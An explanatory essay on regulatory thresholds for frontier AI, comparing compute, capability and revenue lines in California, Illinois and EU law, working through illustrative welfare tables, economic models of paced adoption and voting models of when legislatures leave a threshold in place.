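# Can compute and capability thresholds in AI regulation be both efficient and politically durable?

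## What is a regulatory threshold for frontier AI, and what would it mean for one to last?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The same model can write software, analyse scientific papers and hold a conversation. A few companies make these models, and governments have begun to regulate them separately from other AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state with a frontier law, after California and New York, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

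These laws address harms that are rare and very large. California's statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Most AI developers make nothing that could do this, so the laws apply only above a threshold, such as an amount of computation, a level of ability or a size of company. Setting the threshold where it does the most good is largely a question of costs and benefits, but whether it stays there depends on politics, so a threshold could be efficient without being durable, or the reverse.

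*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned after he vetoed an earlier bill, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity of interest with a fixed value, and those who exceed that value come under more scrutiny.

Regulatory thresholds exempt smaller companies from some duties and help regulators concentrate their attention. Older laws use them for both purposes. The US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve gives extra supervision to American banks with $250 billion or more in assets. California's legislature wanted SB 53 to do both, and the bill's findings call for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

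A threshold is somewhat arbitrary because it imposes a sharp cutoff on risks that, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, mostly vary continuously. Two models whose training compute differed by one per cent can fall on opposite sides of the line, leaving their developers with quite different obligations even though no one could detect a difference in how dangerous the models are.

### Compute, capability and entity thresholds

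Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. In everyday terms, it is one addition or multiplication. The similar term FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed.

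A *compute threshold* covers models whose training took more than a stated number of operations. SB 53 sets the number at 10^26, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed it at the time.

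Compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve, but it has practical advantages. Bommasani and colleagues ask when a quantity becomes known, how easily people can agree on a measurement, and whether an outsider can check it. Compute does well on the first point, because developers estimate it for their own budgets before training starts and so know early which rules will apply. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. Outside checking matters because an earlier AI rule in New York, which let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, suffered from widespread "null compliance". Compute can be checked to some extent, since the firms that run the data centres could in principle confirm a developer's figure.

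A *capability threshold* covers models that can do a stated task or reach a stated level in tests. The EU AI Act uses one to define its top tier of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties, if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so it rises whenever the best models improve, without any amendment to the Act.

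The EU also has a compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, but its legal role is different. The law presumes that a model above it has high-impact capabilities, and the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the best ones. Part of the reason for this shortcut is that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only after it is on the market, according to the Act's preamble (*Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). A threshold based on capabilities alone would often identify models too late to impose duties that must be met before release.

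An *entity threshold* covers developers above a stated size. SB 53 sets one at $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year, including affiliated companies' revenue, and applies it in addition to a compute threshold. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" with a short list of duties. A frontier developer that also exceeds the revenue threshold is a "large frontier developer" with a longer list.

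Bommasani and colleagues are wary of using company size as a criterion, because a small organisation can build an influential model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek did, and a generic size test could cover a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem, because a manufacturer that trains no frontier model has no obligations under the law, whatever its revenue. The law does not solve the first problem. The legislature's findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

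Another kind of threshold is based on a model's reach. The EU lists 10,000 registered business users among the factors the Commission may consider when it designates a model by decision. The three state laws do not use this kind of threshold.

### What hangs on the threshold

The definition of a threshold does not specify how much extra scrutiny begins there, but the amount strongly affects where the threshold should be set.

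The lighter duties mainly require developers to publish information. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to release a short report with each new model, covering such things as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess catastrophic risks and what they do about them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that all nine include a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks and steps to reduce them.

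Audits are a heavier obligation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers, starting in 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor the unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the findings. Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

The strictest duty a threshold can trigger is licensing, under which a developer may not train or release a model without prior official permission. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a capability threshold of this kind to Congress in 2023, when he asked for an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. No American state has gone so far, though Illinois has a rule that is similar in form. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier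 model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The rule does not require an official to find that the model is safe.

A misplaced threshold does more harm when it triggers a heavier duty. It can cover a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. If the duty is to publish a framework, covering a harmless model creates only a little paperwork. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. Missing a dangerous model leaves the public without a document. Under licensing, covering a harmless model keeps a useful product off the market until an official approves it, while missing a dangerous one lets it past what may be the only check.

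Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) argues that licences meant to protect the public came to protect the companies that held them, because a licence excludes everyone who lacks one. Its author chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million radio licences. If that pattern carried over to AI, some developers above the threshold would welcome it and defend it for reasons unrelated to safety. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as the essay also stresses, freely available models make AI unlike the airwaves, which are scarce. A licence is worth less to its holder when customers can get a fair substitute for free.

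A lawmaker can respond to all this by matching heavier duties with higher lines. CSIS describes the EU regime in this way: duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 operations, and duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity begin at 10^25. Small moves in the exponent matter. As of May 2026, CSIS reports, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so that lowering a line from the upper figure to the lower would have raised the number of covered models from three to about eighteen. (Epoch works from estimates, and the true numbers are probably higher.)

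### Three meanings of "durable"

People who ask whether an AI law will last may mean any of three things. They may be asking whether the text will stay in force, with no legislature repealing or amending it and no court or higher law setting it aside. They may be asking whether any coalition with the power to change the law will want to. Or they may be asking whether the rule will still pick out the models it was meant for.

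Even if the legislature never changes California's 10^26 line, the rule could come to cover far more models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule written in 2025 for a handful of exceptional systems would then cover a couple of hundred. This is called drift, a change in what a rule does because the technology moved while the text stayed the same. The projection counts models rather than newly burdened companies. A single developer can release many models, and the $500 million revenue line would still exempt smaller developers from the longer list of duties.

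Such a threshold could still be politically stable. The newly covered developers would have a reason to ask for a higher threshold, while people worried about efficient models that fall below it might want a lower one. If neither side has the votes, the threshold stays where it is, even though nearly everyone dislikes it. If one side wins a majority at an election, the threshold remains in force for the months until the new members vote to change it, but it is no longer politically stable.

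A threshold that fits well and suits every winning coalition in California could still fall if Congress passed a law displacing state rules, which lawyers call preemption. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws in March 2026. A threshold's number can also outlast the rule that set it. Biden's executive order is no longer in force, but CSIS finds that the order's compute figure remains the reference point for most state bills.

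Keeping a threshold fit for its purpose can require changing the number. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the EU's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example as algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. If the Commission one day replaces 10^25 with a larger figure, it seems more sensible to say that the rule lasted because its figure was changed than to say that the threshold lasted only a few years. California has a weaker arrangement. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, the first by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

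Survival of the text is the easiest of the three to observe and the least informative. A threshold could stay in law for twenty years and still fail to do what its drafters wanted because it covers the wrong models.

### Adding up gains and counting votes

A threshold is *welfare-optimal* if it maximizes harm avoided minus compliance cost, summed over everyone. This is a benchmark that no one can look up, particularly as experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are. A threshold is *politically stable* if no coalition able to change the law would replace it with another. Stability therefore depends on the legislature's rules as well as its members' opinions. With the same opinions in the chamber, a threshold that is stable where a governor can veto bills may not be stable where a bare majority can change the law.

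The tests can conflict because the welfare test adds up how much each person stands to gain or lose, while a vote counts only whether each person stands to gain or lose.

Suppose that lowering a threshold would cost each of 60 voters $10 by making software more expensive, and would spare each of 40 others an expected $50 of harm. The gains total $2,000 and the losses $600, so the change passes the first test, but it loses the vote 60 to 40. Now suppose instead that the 60 would gain $10 each and the 40 would lose $50 each, perhaps because the 40 work for developers who would have to comply. The change wins the vote, even though it leaves the 100 voters $1,400 worse off in total. In real legislatures, representatives vote instead of citizens, but each representative's vote also counts the same however much her constituents have at stake.

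A bargain could in principle close the gap. In the first case, the 40 could pay each of the 60 voters $15 and still come out ahead, and the change would then pass unanimously. Such bargains look hard to strike in frontier AI. Developers know what compliance will cost them and can say what payment they would accept. But the people a safety rule would save from a catastrophe do not know who they are, so it is hard to see who would pay on their behalf.

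## Where would a threshold lie if it were set only to maximise welfare?

Suppose one official sets the threshold, needs nobody's vote, and cares only about harm avoided minus compliance cost. She could start by considering each model separately. Let x be a model's training compute, b(x) the expected harm avoided by covering a model of that size, and c the cost of compliance. Covering the model is worthwhile if b(x) is at least c.

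A threshold makes this decision for every model at once, so the welfare of a threshold t is a sum:

W(t) = Σ [b(x) − c], over all models with x above t

If b rises with compute, the best threshold lies where b(x) equals c. A higher threshold leaves out models that are worth covering, and a lower one includes models that cost more to cover than the benefit of covering them. The number of models of each size does not affect where the best threshold lies, but it determines how much society loses if the official sets the threshold elsewhere.

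The harm avoided is smaller than the total harm a model might do. If a safety framework cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, then b is $20 million. The other $20 million of expected harm remains with or without the rule, so avoiding it isn't a benefit of the rule. So even a very dangerous model isn't worth covering if the duty doesn't reduce the danger.

### An illustrative example

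The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of real costs or risks. Compliance costs $10 million per model. Each compute band spans half a power of ten, so its upper limit is a little over three times its lower limit.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models a year | Harm avoided per model | Net gain per model | Net gain for the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^25.5 | 60 | $2m | −$8m | −$480m |
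| 10^25.5 to 10^26 | 40 | $6m | −$4m | −$160m |
| 10^26 to 10^26.5 | 20 | $20m | $10m | $200m |
| Above 10^26.5 | 10 | $80m | $70m | $700m |

The best threshold is 10^26, which yields $900 million a year. A threshold of 10^26.5 covers only the top band and yields $700 million. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.5 adds models that aren't worth covering, and the total falls to $740 million. At 10^25 it is $260 million.

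The lowest threshold avoids the most harm, $1.56 billion a year compared with $1.2 billion at 10^26. But it costs developers $1.3 billion instead of $300 million, so society would pay an extra $1 billion to avoid an extra $360 million of harm.

The official needs only a rough estimate of the compliance cost, because with these harm figures 10^26 is the best of the four thresholds for any cost between $6 million and $20 million a model. The best threshold would rise to 10^26.5 if a heavier duty cost $25 million and avoided no more harm, and fall to 10^25.5 if a lighter one cost $4 million and avoided just as much. This is the welfare argument for setting higher thresholds for heavier duties, as the EU does, although it weakens if the heavier duty also prevents more harm.

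Assuming a single cost per model is a simplification, because a company can write one safety framework and apply it to all its models. Its second model therefore costs less to cover than its first, which is a reason to count developers as well as models.

The harm figures are also averages. Suppose that two of the 40 models between 10^25.5 and 10^26 have a b of $100 million each, perhaps because their developers trained them unusually efficiently, and the other 38 have a b of about $1 million each. The average is still about $6 million, so the best compute threshold still leaves out the whole band. A capability test that identified those two models would add about $180 million a year, less the cost of testing.

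### When no one knows the harm

Nobody has a table like this for real models. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a forecasting study in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of estimates of extreme AI risk differ by a factor of about 100. A range that wide could justify almost any policy. If the true harm figures were a tenth of those in the table, no model would be worth covering, because covering a model even in the top band would avoid only $8 million of harm. If they were ten times as large, every model above 10^25 would be worth covering.

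An official who is neutral about risk should use the average of the estimates she finds credible, and high estimates pull an average up more than low ones pull it down. Suppose she gives equal weight to the table's figures, figures a tenth as large, and figures ten times as large. Their average is 3.7 times the table's figures, which lowers the best threshold to 10^25.5. Wide disagreement therefore tends to favour a lower threshold, even for her. But the result depends on how much weight the high estimates deserve, which is what the experts disagree about.

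### Developers who stay just under the line

The analysis so far treats each model's size as fixed, but a developer can choose a size with the threshold in mind. French firms have long faced a similar choice because many French labour laws start to apply at 50 employees.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) estimates what these laws cost, using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. It starts from a standard economic model in which people differ in managerial talent and better managers run larger firms. It then adds an extra labour cost for firms with 50 or more employees, and estimates that cost from actual firm sizes.

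"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The welfare loss was 3.4 per cent of GDP, but would have been 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. More than half the loss therefore depended on wages being slow to adjust. Workers lost the most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained.

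Some of the apparent shrinking may have been misreporting. French data show a peak in the number of firms with 49 employees, but *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, a 2022 working paper, finds that peak only in the sizes employers declare in tax documents, not in sizes reconstructed from individual workers' social security records. Many employers seem to have misreported their size instead of limiting it. If so, the paper concludes, the welfare costs may be smaller than some studies found by assuming perfect compliance.

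AI developers could do either of these things, though we can only infer that they would behave like French employers. A developer planning a run of 10^26.1 operations could get below 10^26 by cutting about a fifth of them. One planning 10^27 would have to cut nine-tenths, so it would presumably comply with the duty instead. We would therefore expect trimming mainly among runs planned just above the threshold, and more of it when the duty is heavier.

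In the illustrative example, suppose that five developers each trim a model from just above 10^26 to below it, and that the smaller models are about as dangerous as the original ones. Society loses $10 million of net benefit on each model, plus whatever value the developer sacrificed by trimming it. That value must be less than $10 million a model, or the developers would have complied instead. The total loss is therefore between $50 million and $100 million a year, whereas raising the threshold to 10^26.5 would lose $200 million.

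A developer that misreports its compute doesn't have to make its model smaller, so it gives up nothing, and the public still goes without the protection. The French evidence suggests that checking reported compute against data-centre records could matter as much as choosing the right threshold.

### Waiting for evidence or gathering it

So far, the official has decided once, using fixed estimates. She could also restrain AI now and relax later, or allow it now and tighten later. Several recent economics papers compare these approaches when society is still learning how dangerous a technology is. None studies compute thresholds, so applying their results to such thresholds is an inference.

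*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, at a date no one can predict. If it does, every sector still using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful it has become. Some sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others cannot. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

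A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output it gains now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. This is the same comparison as between b and c, with forgone output as the loss from restraint.

Society also learns as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance should be down to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

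The best policy is therefore gradual adoption, starting with the least dangerous sectors. Adoption usually speeds up once people are fairly confident that the technology is safe. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8 per cent.

If a disaster would do enough damage, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's abilities. And when output grows quickly, most of its value lies in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. In sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the value of what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

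The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on the model's assumptions and shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the adopting sectors could not switch back, and that damages run from one to five times a sector's output. They also start the two technologies at equal quality, so delaying the switch loses nothing at first. Someone who thinks that AI is already much better than what it replaces would get a faster schedule from the same equations.

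They also assume that society learns just as quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025) rejects this assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. If harms can be discovered only through use, society learns nothing about them by waiting. Adopting sooner brings earlier benefits and reveals the harms while regulators can still respond. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, this turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

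But finding a harm early helps only if society can then act on it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe Gans as arguing for faster adoption when adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They name learning through early use as a subject for future work.

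Each view seems right about different harms. A laboratory can test whether a model helps with making a biological weapon before releasing it, but nobody can find out how a chatbot changes the habits of millions of people until millions of people use it. Frontier AI laws are mostly about harms of the first kind, and waiting for those to happen would be a terrible way to learn about them, so I think Gans's argument applies less strongly to these laws than to AI in general.

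The disagreement also matters much more for licensing than for disclosure. A licensing requirement can keep a model off the market, which delays whatever people would have learned from using it. A duty to publish test results and report incidents causes very little delay and also produces evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy" because better evidence allows better policy later.

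Evidence of this kind can justify covering models that the simple rule would leave out. Suppose covering the 40 illustrative models between 10^25.5 and 10^26 has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding only $1 million of harm per model and a 5 per cent chance of avoiding $101 million per model. The average is $6 million, so covering them for a year loses an expected $160 million. But if that year's reports showed which figure was right, there would be a 5 per cent chance of learning that covering these models is worth $3.64 billion a year. That chance is worth an average of $182 million a year from then on, enough to recover the first year's loss within another year. Real reports would probably be less conclusive, but covering only a few of the 40 might be enough.

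### Taxes, trials and caps

An official who knows how cautious to be must still get developers to act accordingly. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm that a company imposes on others. In Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, a separate tax for each sector produces the ideal pace of adoption. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, so it fails if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the ones where firms themselves have least to fear. Under a simpler policy, sectors below a chosen level of potential damage may adopt freely, and those above it must wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some version of this policy always improves on doing nothing. It is a threshold, but it sorts uses of AI by potential damage instead of sorting models by compute.

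These taxes work because everyone in the analysis agrees about the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assume instead that developers are more optimistic than the regulator and that the regulator can't tell how optimistic each one is. Suppose a release is worth $50 million to a developer, who expects it to cause $20 million of harm, while the regulator expects $100 million. If the developer must pay for whatever harm occurs, it will still go ahead, because it expects to pay only $20 million. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it has.

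The regulator could tax developers in advance for the harm she expects. That can stop a harmful release, but it doesn't ensure that trials are the right size. At any tax rate, a more optimistic developer will test its product on more people. The regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many people may use a new product. If each user's benefit is at least as large as the harm their use is expected to cause everyone, the developer may release the product to the whole population at once. Otherwise the developer may release it only to a limited group, and the regulator uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. They prove that this policy gives the best possible result even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe. They compare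 it with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In their analysis, developers run such trials voluntarily, but on more people than is best for society.

Their proof measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so a more optimistic developer could accept the mathematics and still think the policy was too strict. If the developer turned out to be right, the policy would have been too strict. Their main case also assumes that a release can be undone. If it can't, trials lose their value in their two-period model, and the regulator allows only products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude instead that irreversibility is a reason to adopt gradually, because in their analysis waiting is enough to produce information.

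Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume the regulator knows even less. A developer learns privately about a technology's dangers as it works, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. They look for the policy that does best when the developer's learning goes as badly as possible for society. That policy is a fixed fee to begin development, no further tax, and a hard limit on how far development may go.

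Below the limit, the developer pays no further tax, so it is free to respond to what it learns. It cares less about the harm than society does, so if bad news persuades it to stop, society would want it to stop too. The limit protects against a developer that keeps going because nothing has gone wrong yet, when a regulator with the same information would have stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a limit the outcome can be arbitrarily bad, even with a steady tax on each further step. That danger seems especially relevant to frontier AI, where the worst harms are rare and a long period without harm is weak evidence of safety.

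In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that society learns about a technology both by scaling it up, as in Gans, and by letting time pass, as in Acemoglu and Lensman. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The best policy is a limit on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as she learns. She sets the limit at the speed she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and knew only what she knows now. A developer may go slower, and society benefits on average when it does, because the developer has probably learned something worrying.

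The argument applies to making the technology safer as well as to understanding it. If safety research can make a dangerous technology safe, but doing so is harder at larger scales, waiting becomes more valuable, and the result is still a speed limit.

These caps resemble licensing more than disclosure, because developers may not exceed them. They are the best policy only if policies are judged by the outcomes they guarantee. A regulator with good reason to think she knew how developers learn could do better on average with a policy designed around that knowledge. The theorems establish the form of the limit but not its value, which would depend on the same disputed estimates of harm as the table.

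Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask whether the regulator would keep to such a limit after announcing it. She might want to change it after seeing what a developer did, and a developer that expected this might act to influence her. They prove that, among policies with the best guarantee against both unknown learning and unknown developer preferences, the adjustable speed limit is the only one she would never have reason to abandon, at least when the technology can take only a finite number of levels. This is a kind of durability, but it assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, and a legislature's goals can change at the next election.

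## When would a legislature leave that threshold alone?

Suppose a legislature of five members sets the threshold instead of the official. The costs and harms in the illustrative example stay the same, so a threshold of 10^26 still yields $900 million a year and 10^26.5 still yields $700 million. This section uses general models of voting, mostly about public spending or the US Congress. None deals with AI, so applying them to AI thresholds is an inference.

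Each member has a favourite threshold and votes for whichever option is nearer to it, measuring distance in powers of ten. Evans wants no rule, which the example treats as a threshold of 10^27.5 that no model reaches.

| Member | Favourite threshold | 10^26 or 10^26.5? | 10^26 or no rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Brown | 10^25.5 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Clark | 10^26.5 | 10^26.5 | 10^26 |
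| Davis | 10^26.5 | 10^26.5 | 10^26 |
| Evans | No rule (10^27.5) | 10^26.5 | No rule |

### The member in the middle

Under simple majority rule, 10^26 loses to 10^26.5 by three votes to two. No other threshold can beat 10^26.5 either, because Clark, Davis and Evans would vote against any lower one, and everyone except Evans would vote against any higher one. The stable threshold therefore costs society $200 million a year compared with the best one.

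This is an example of the median voter theorem, which *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) traces to earlier work by Bowen and Black. If the members are ordered from strictest to most lenient, the median member is the one in the middle. She and everyone stricter will vote against any threshold higher than her favourite, and together they make a majority. She and everyone more lenient likewise make a majority against any lower threshold, so her favourite beats every alternative.

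The theorem requires each member to like a threshold less the further it is from their favourite. A member who wanted either a very strict law or none, because they thought a moderate one would give false comfort, would not meet this condition.

### The power to propose

The theorem also assumes someone can always propose the median member's preferred option. In practice, a committee chair or party leader may control which bills reach a vote. Romer and Rosenthal studied an extreme case, in which one person makes a single proposal and voters must accept it or keep the existing rule. They were thinking of local spending referendums, where the proposer might be a school superintendent who wants the largest budget voters will approve.

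Suppose there is no AI law yet and Adams chairs the committee. Clark and Davis would like 10^26.5, but they would accept anything down to 10^25.5, because that is no further from their favourite than having no rule. This assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that an indifferent member votes yes. Adams can therefore get 10^25.5, a tenth of the threshold the median member wanted.

She would have less power if a weak law already existed. If the threshold were already 10^27, Clark and Davis would reject anything below 10^26, and if it were 10^26.5, they would reject any change. Romer and Rosenthal show that the worse the existing rule is for the voters, the more the proposer can get from them. A weak first law may therefore make a strict second one harder to pass, even if supporters of the first meant it as a step toward the second.

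The same logic makes expiry dates risky. In the 1970s, Congress considered bills that would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies it was meant to control, because legislators who couldn't bear to lose a programme might accept an inflated budget to save it. Similarly, if an AI law with a 10^26 threshold were about to expire, Adams could use the prospect of having no rule to get the legislature to accept 10^25.5. If Evans chaired the committee instead, he could let the law expire.

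Chairs of real committees probably have less power than this. Romer and Rosenthal note that legislatures give members more chances than referendums do to trade votes, form coalitions and come up with alternatives.

### When a bare majority is not enough

*Pivotal politics, partisan polarization, and policy predictability* points out that models in which policy simply follows the median member can't explain gridlock or drift. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel offered an explanation in his 1998 book *Pivotal Politics*. He argued that the pivotal legislator in the US Congress is usually the one whose vote overrides a presidential veto or ends a filibuster (when senators hold up a bill by refusing to end debate), rather than the one who completes a simple majority.

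Ending a filibuster takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *Revolving Gridlock*, a book by David Brady and Craig Volden, shows which policies can't be changed under these rules. If senators are numbered from 1, the most liberal, to 100, the most conservative, then senators 1 to 41 can block any move further right from a policy that is already to the right of senator 41's favourite. If the president is conservative, senators 67 to 100 can sustain his veto of any move further left from a policy that is already to the left of senator 67's favourite. Nobody can change a policy that lies between those two senators' favourites, a range called the blocking interval. Under a liberal president, the interval runs from senator 34 to senator 60.

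Brady and Volden illustrate this with the federal minimum wage. In 1977 Congress voted to raise it in steps from $2.30 to $3.35 an hour. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the Senate still had enough liberals to filibuster a cut, but too few to override his veto of an increase. The wage stayed at $3.35 throughout the 1980s while inflation reduced what it could buy, which is an example of drift. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against an increase, seven short of the 60 needed. The deadlock ended in 1989, after inflation had left the wage far below what most members wanted.

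Tests of Krehbiel's theory against congressional records have had mixed results, and the filibuster seems to explain little before the 1970s. But the theory's basic point, that a change needs more support when more people can block it, doesn't depend on how well the theory fits Congress.

Now suppose that changing the law takes a two-thirds majority, which in a chamber of five means four votes. If there is no rule to begin with, a threshold of 10^26 passes by four votes to one, because Clark and Davis prefer it to having none. It then survives, because Clark, Davis and Evans have only three votes to raise it, and Adams and Brown have only two to lower it.

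The blocking interval runs from 10^25.5 to 10^26.5. Below 10^25.5, four members want a higher threshold, and above 10^26.5, four want a lower one. More generally, if a change needs k votes out of n, the interval runs from the favourite of member n − k + 1 to that of member k, counting from the strictest. With three votes out of five, both are the third member, so the interval shrinks to the median member's favourite. With five out of five, the interval runs from 10^25 to no rule, so any threshold would be safe once enacted, but Evans would block any threshold from being enacted.

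A veto usually protects a law in only one direction, because a governor vetoes only the changes she dislikes. Suppose a bill needs three votes and the governor's signature, or four votes without it. If the governor is as strict as Adams, she vetoes any attempt to raise the threshold from 10^26, and her opponents have only three of the four votes they need to override her. If she agrees with Evans, Clark, Davis and Evans pass a bill raising it to 10^26.5 and she signs it. So a new governor could make the threshold unstable even if no seat in the chamber changed hands.

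### Today's law as tomorrow's starting point

When a legislature passes a law, it also sets the starting point for the next legislature. Members who think ahead may therefore vote differently than they would if each vote stood alone, as we have assumed so far.

In this case, the legislature again uses simple majority rule and has a new committee chair every session. Adams chairs first and gets 10^25.5. Evans chairs next. Clark and Davis dislike 10^25.5 as much as having no rule, so they let him repeal the law. The legislature can keep switching between 10^25.5 and no rule until Clark or Davis becomes chair and proposes 10^26.5, which no later chair can change. If every member is equally likely to be chair in each session, this takes two and a half sessions on average.

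Baron (1996), in *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, reaches a more general version of this result for programmes that continue until a legislature changes them. These programmes may grow or shrink for a while, but under majority rule they eventually settle at the median. Legislators in the model know that their successors can undo their work, which Baron calls "the durability problem", so they may choose a policy that limits how far those successors can move it.

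Adams might propose a threshold ten times as high as the one she could get now if she expected Evans to chair the next two sessions and wanted to minimise her total distance from the law over all three. If she takes 10^25.5 now, Evans repeals it, and her distances are 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5, or 5.5 in total. If she proposes 10^26.5, Evans can't move it, so her distance is 1.5 in each session, or 4.5 in total.

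Concern for the future can also stop legislators from fixing a law they agree is wrong. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study negotiators whose preferences change over time and whose last agreement stays in force until they reach another. Suppose the threshold is 10^25.5, and Brown and Clark must both consent to any change. This year the risks look unusually low, and both would prefer 10^26.5. But Brown expects the next three years to be more ordinary. She will then want 10^25.5 back, and Clark will refuse. If each year with the wrong threshold is equally bad for her, raising it now would spare her one such year and give her three. She therefore votes no, and the threshold stays at 10^25.5.

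Dziuda and Loeper find that negotiators disagree more often when their decisions carry over into later negotiations. Talks can break down completely even between people with almost identical preferences, if they care enough about the future. A legislature could therefore leave a compute threshold alone for years after most members conclude it is too low, because the stricter members fear that once it was raised, they could never lower it again.

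### When the best threshold is also stable

An efficient threshold can still be stable. Under simple majority rule, it is stable if it is the one the median member prefers. Under a rule that requires more votes, it is stable if it lies anywhere in the blocking interval. The second condition is easier to meet, especially in a divided chamber, where the interval is wide.

But a wide interval also protects bad thresholds. When a change needs four votes, 10^25.5 and 10^26.5 are as safe as 10^26, although they are worth $740 million and $700 million instead of $900 million. The outcome depends on which threshold the legislature passes first. If it passes 10^26.5, then 10^26 can never replace it, because only Adams and Brown prefer 10^26.

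Nothing guarantees that the best threshold will meet either condition, because a vote doesn't show how strongly a member feels. Leaving aside the dollar figures, suppose that each member's constituents lose an amount equal to the distance between the law and that member's favourite. The five losses add up to 4 at 10^26 and 3.5 at 10^26.5, so the majority's choice is also the better one. If the losses instead equal the square of the distance, the total is still 4 at 10^26 but rises to 4.25 at 10^26.5, which makes 10^26 better. The members' votes don't change, so 10^26.5 still wins.

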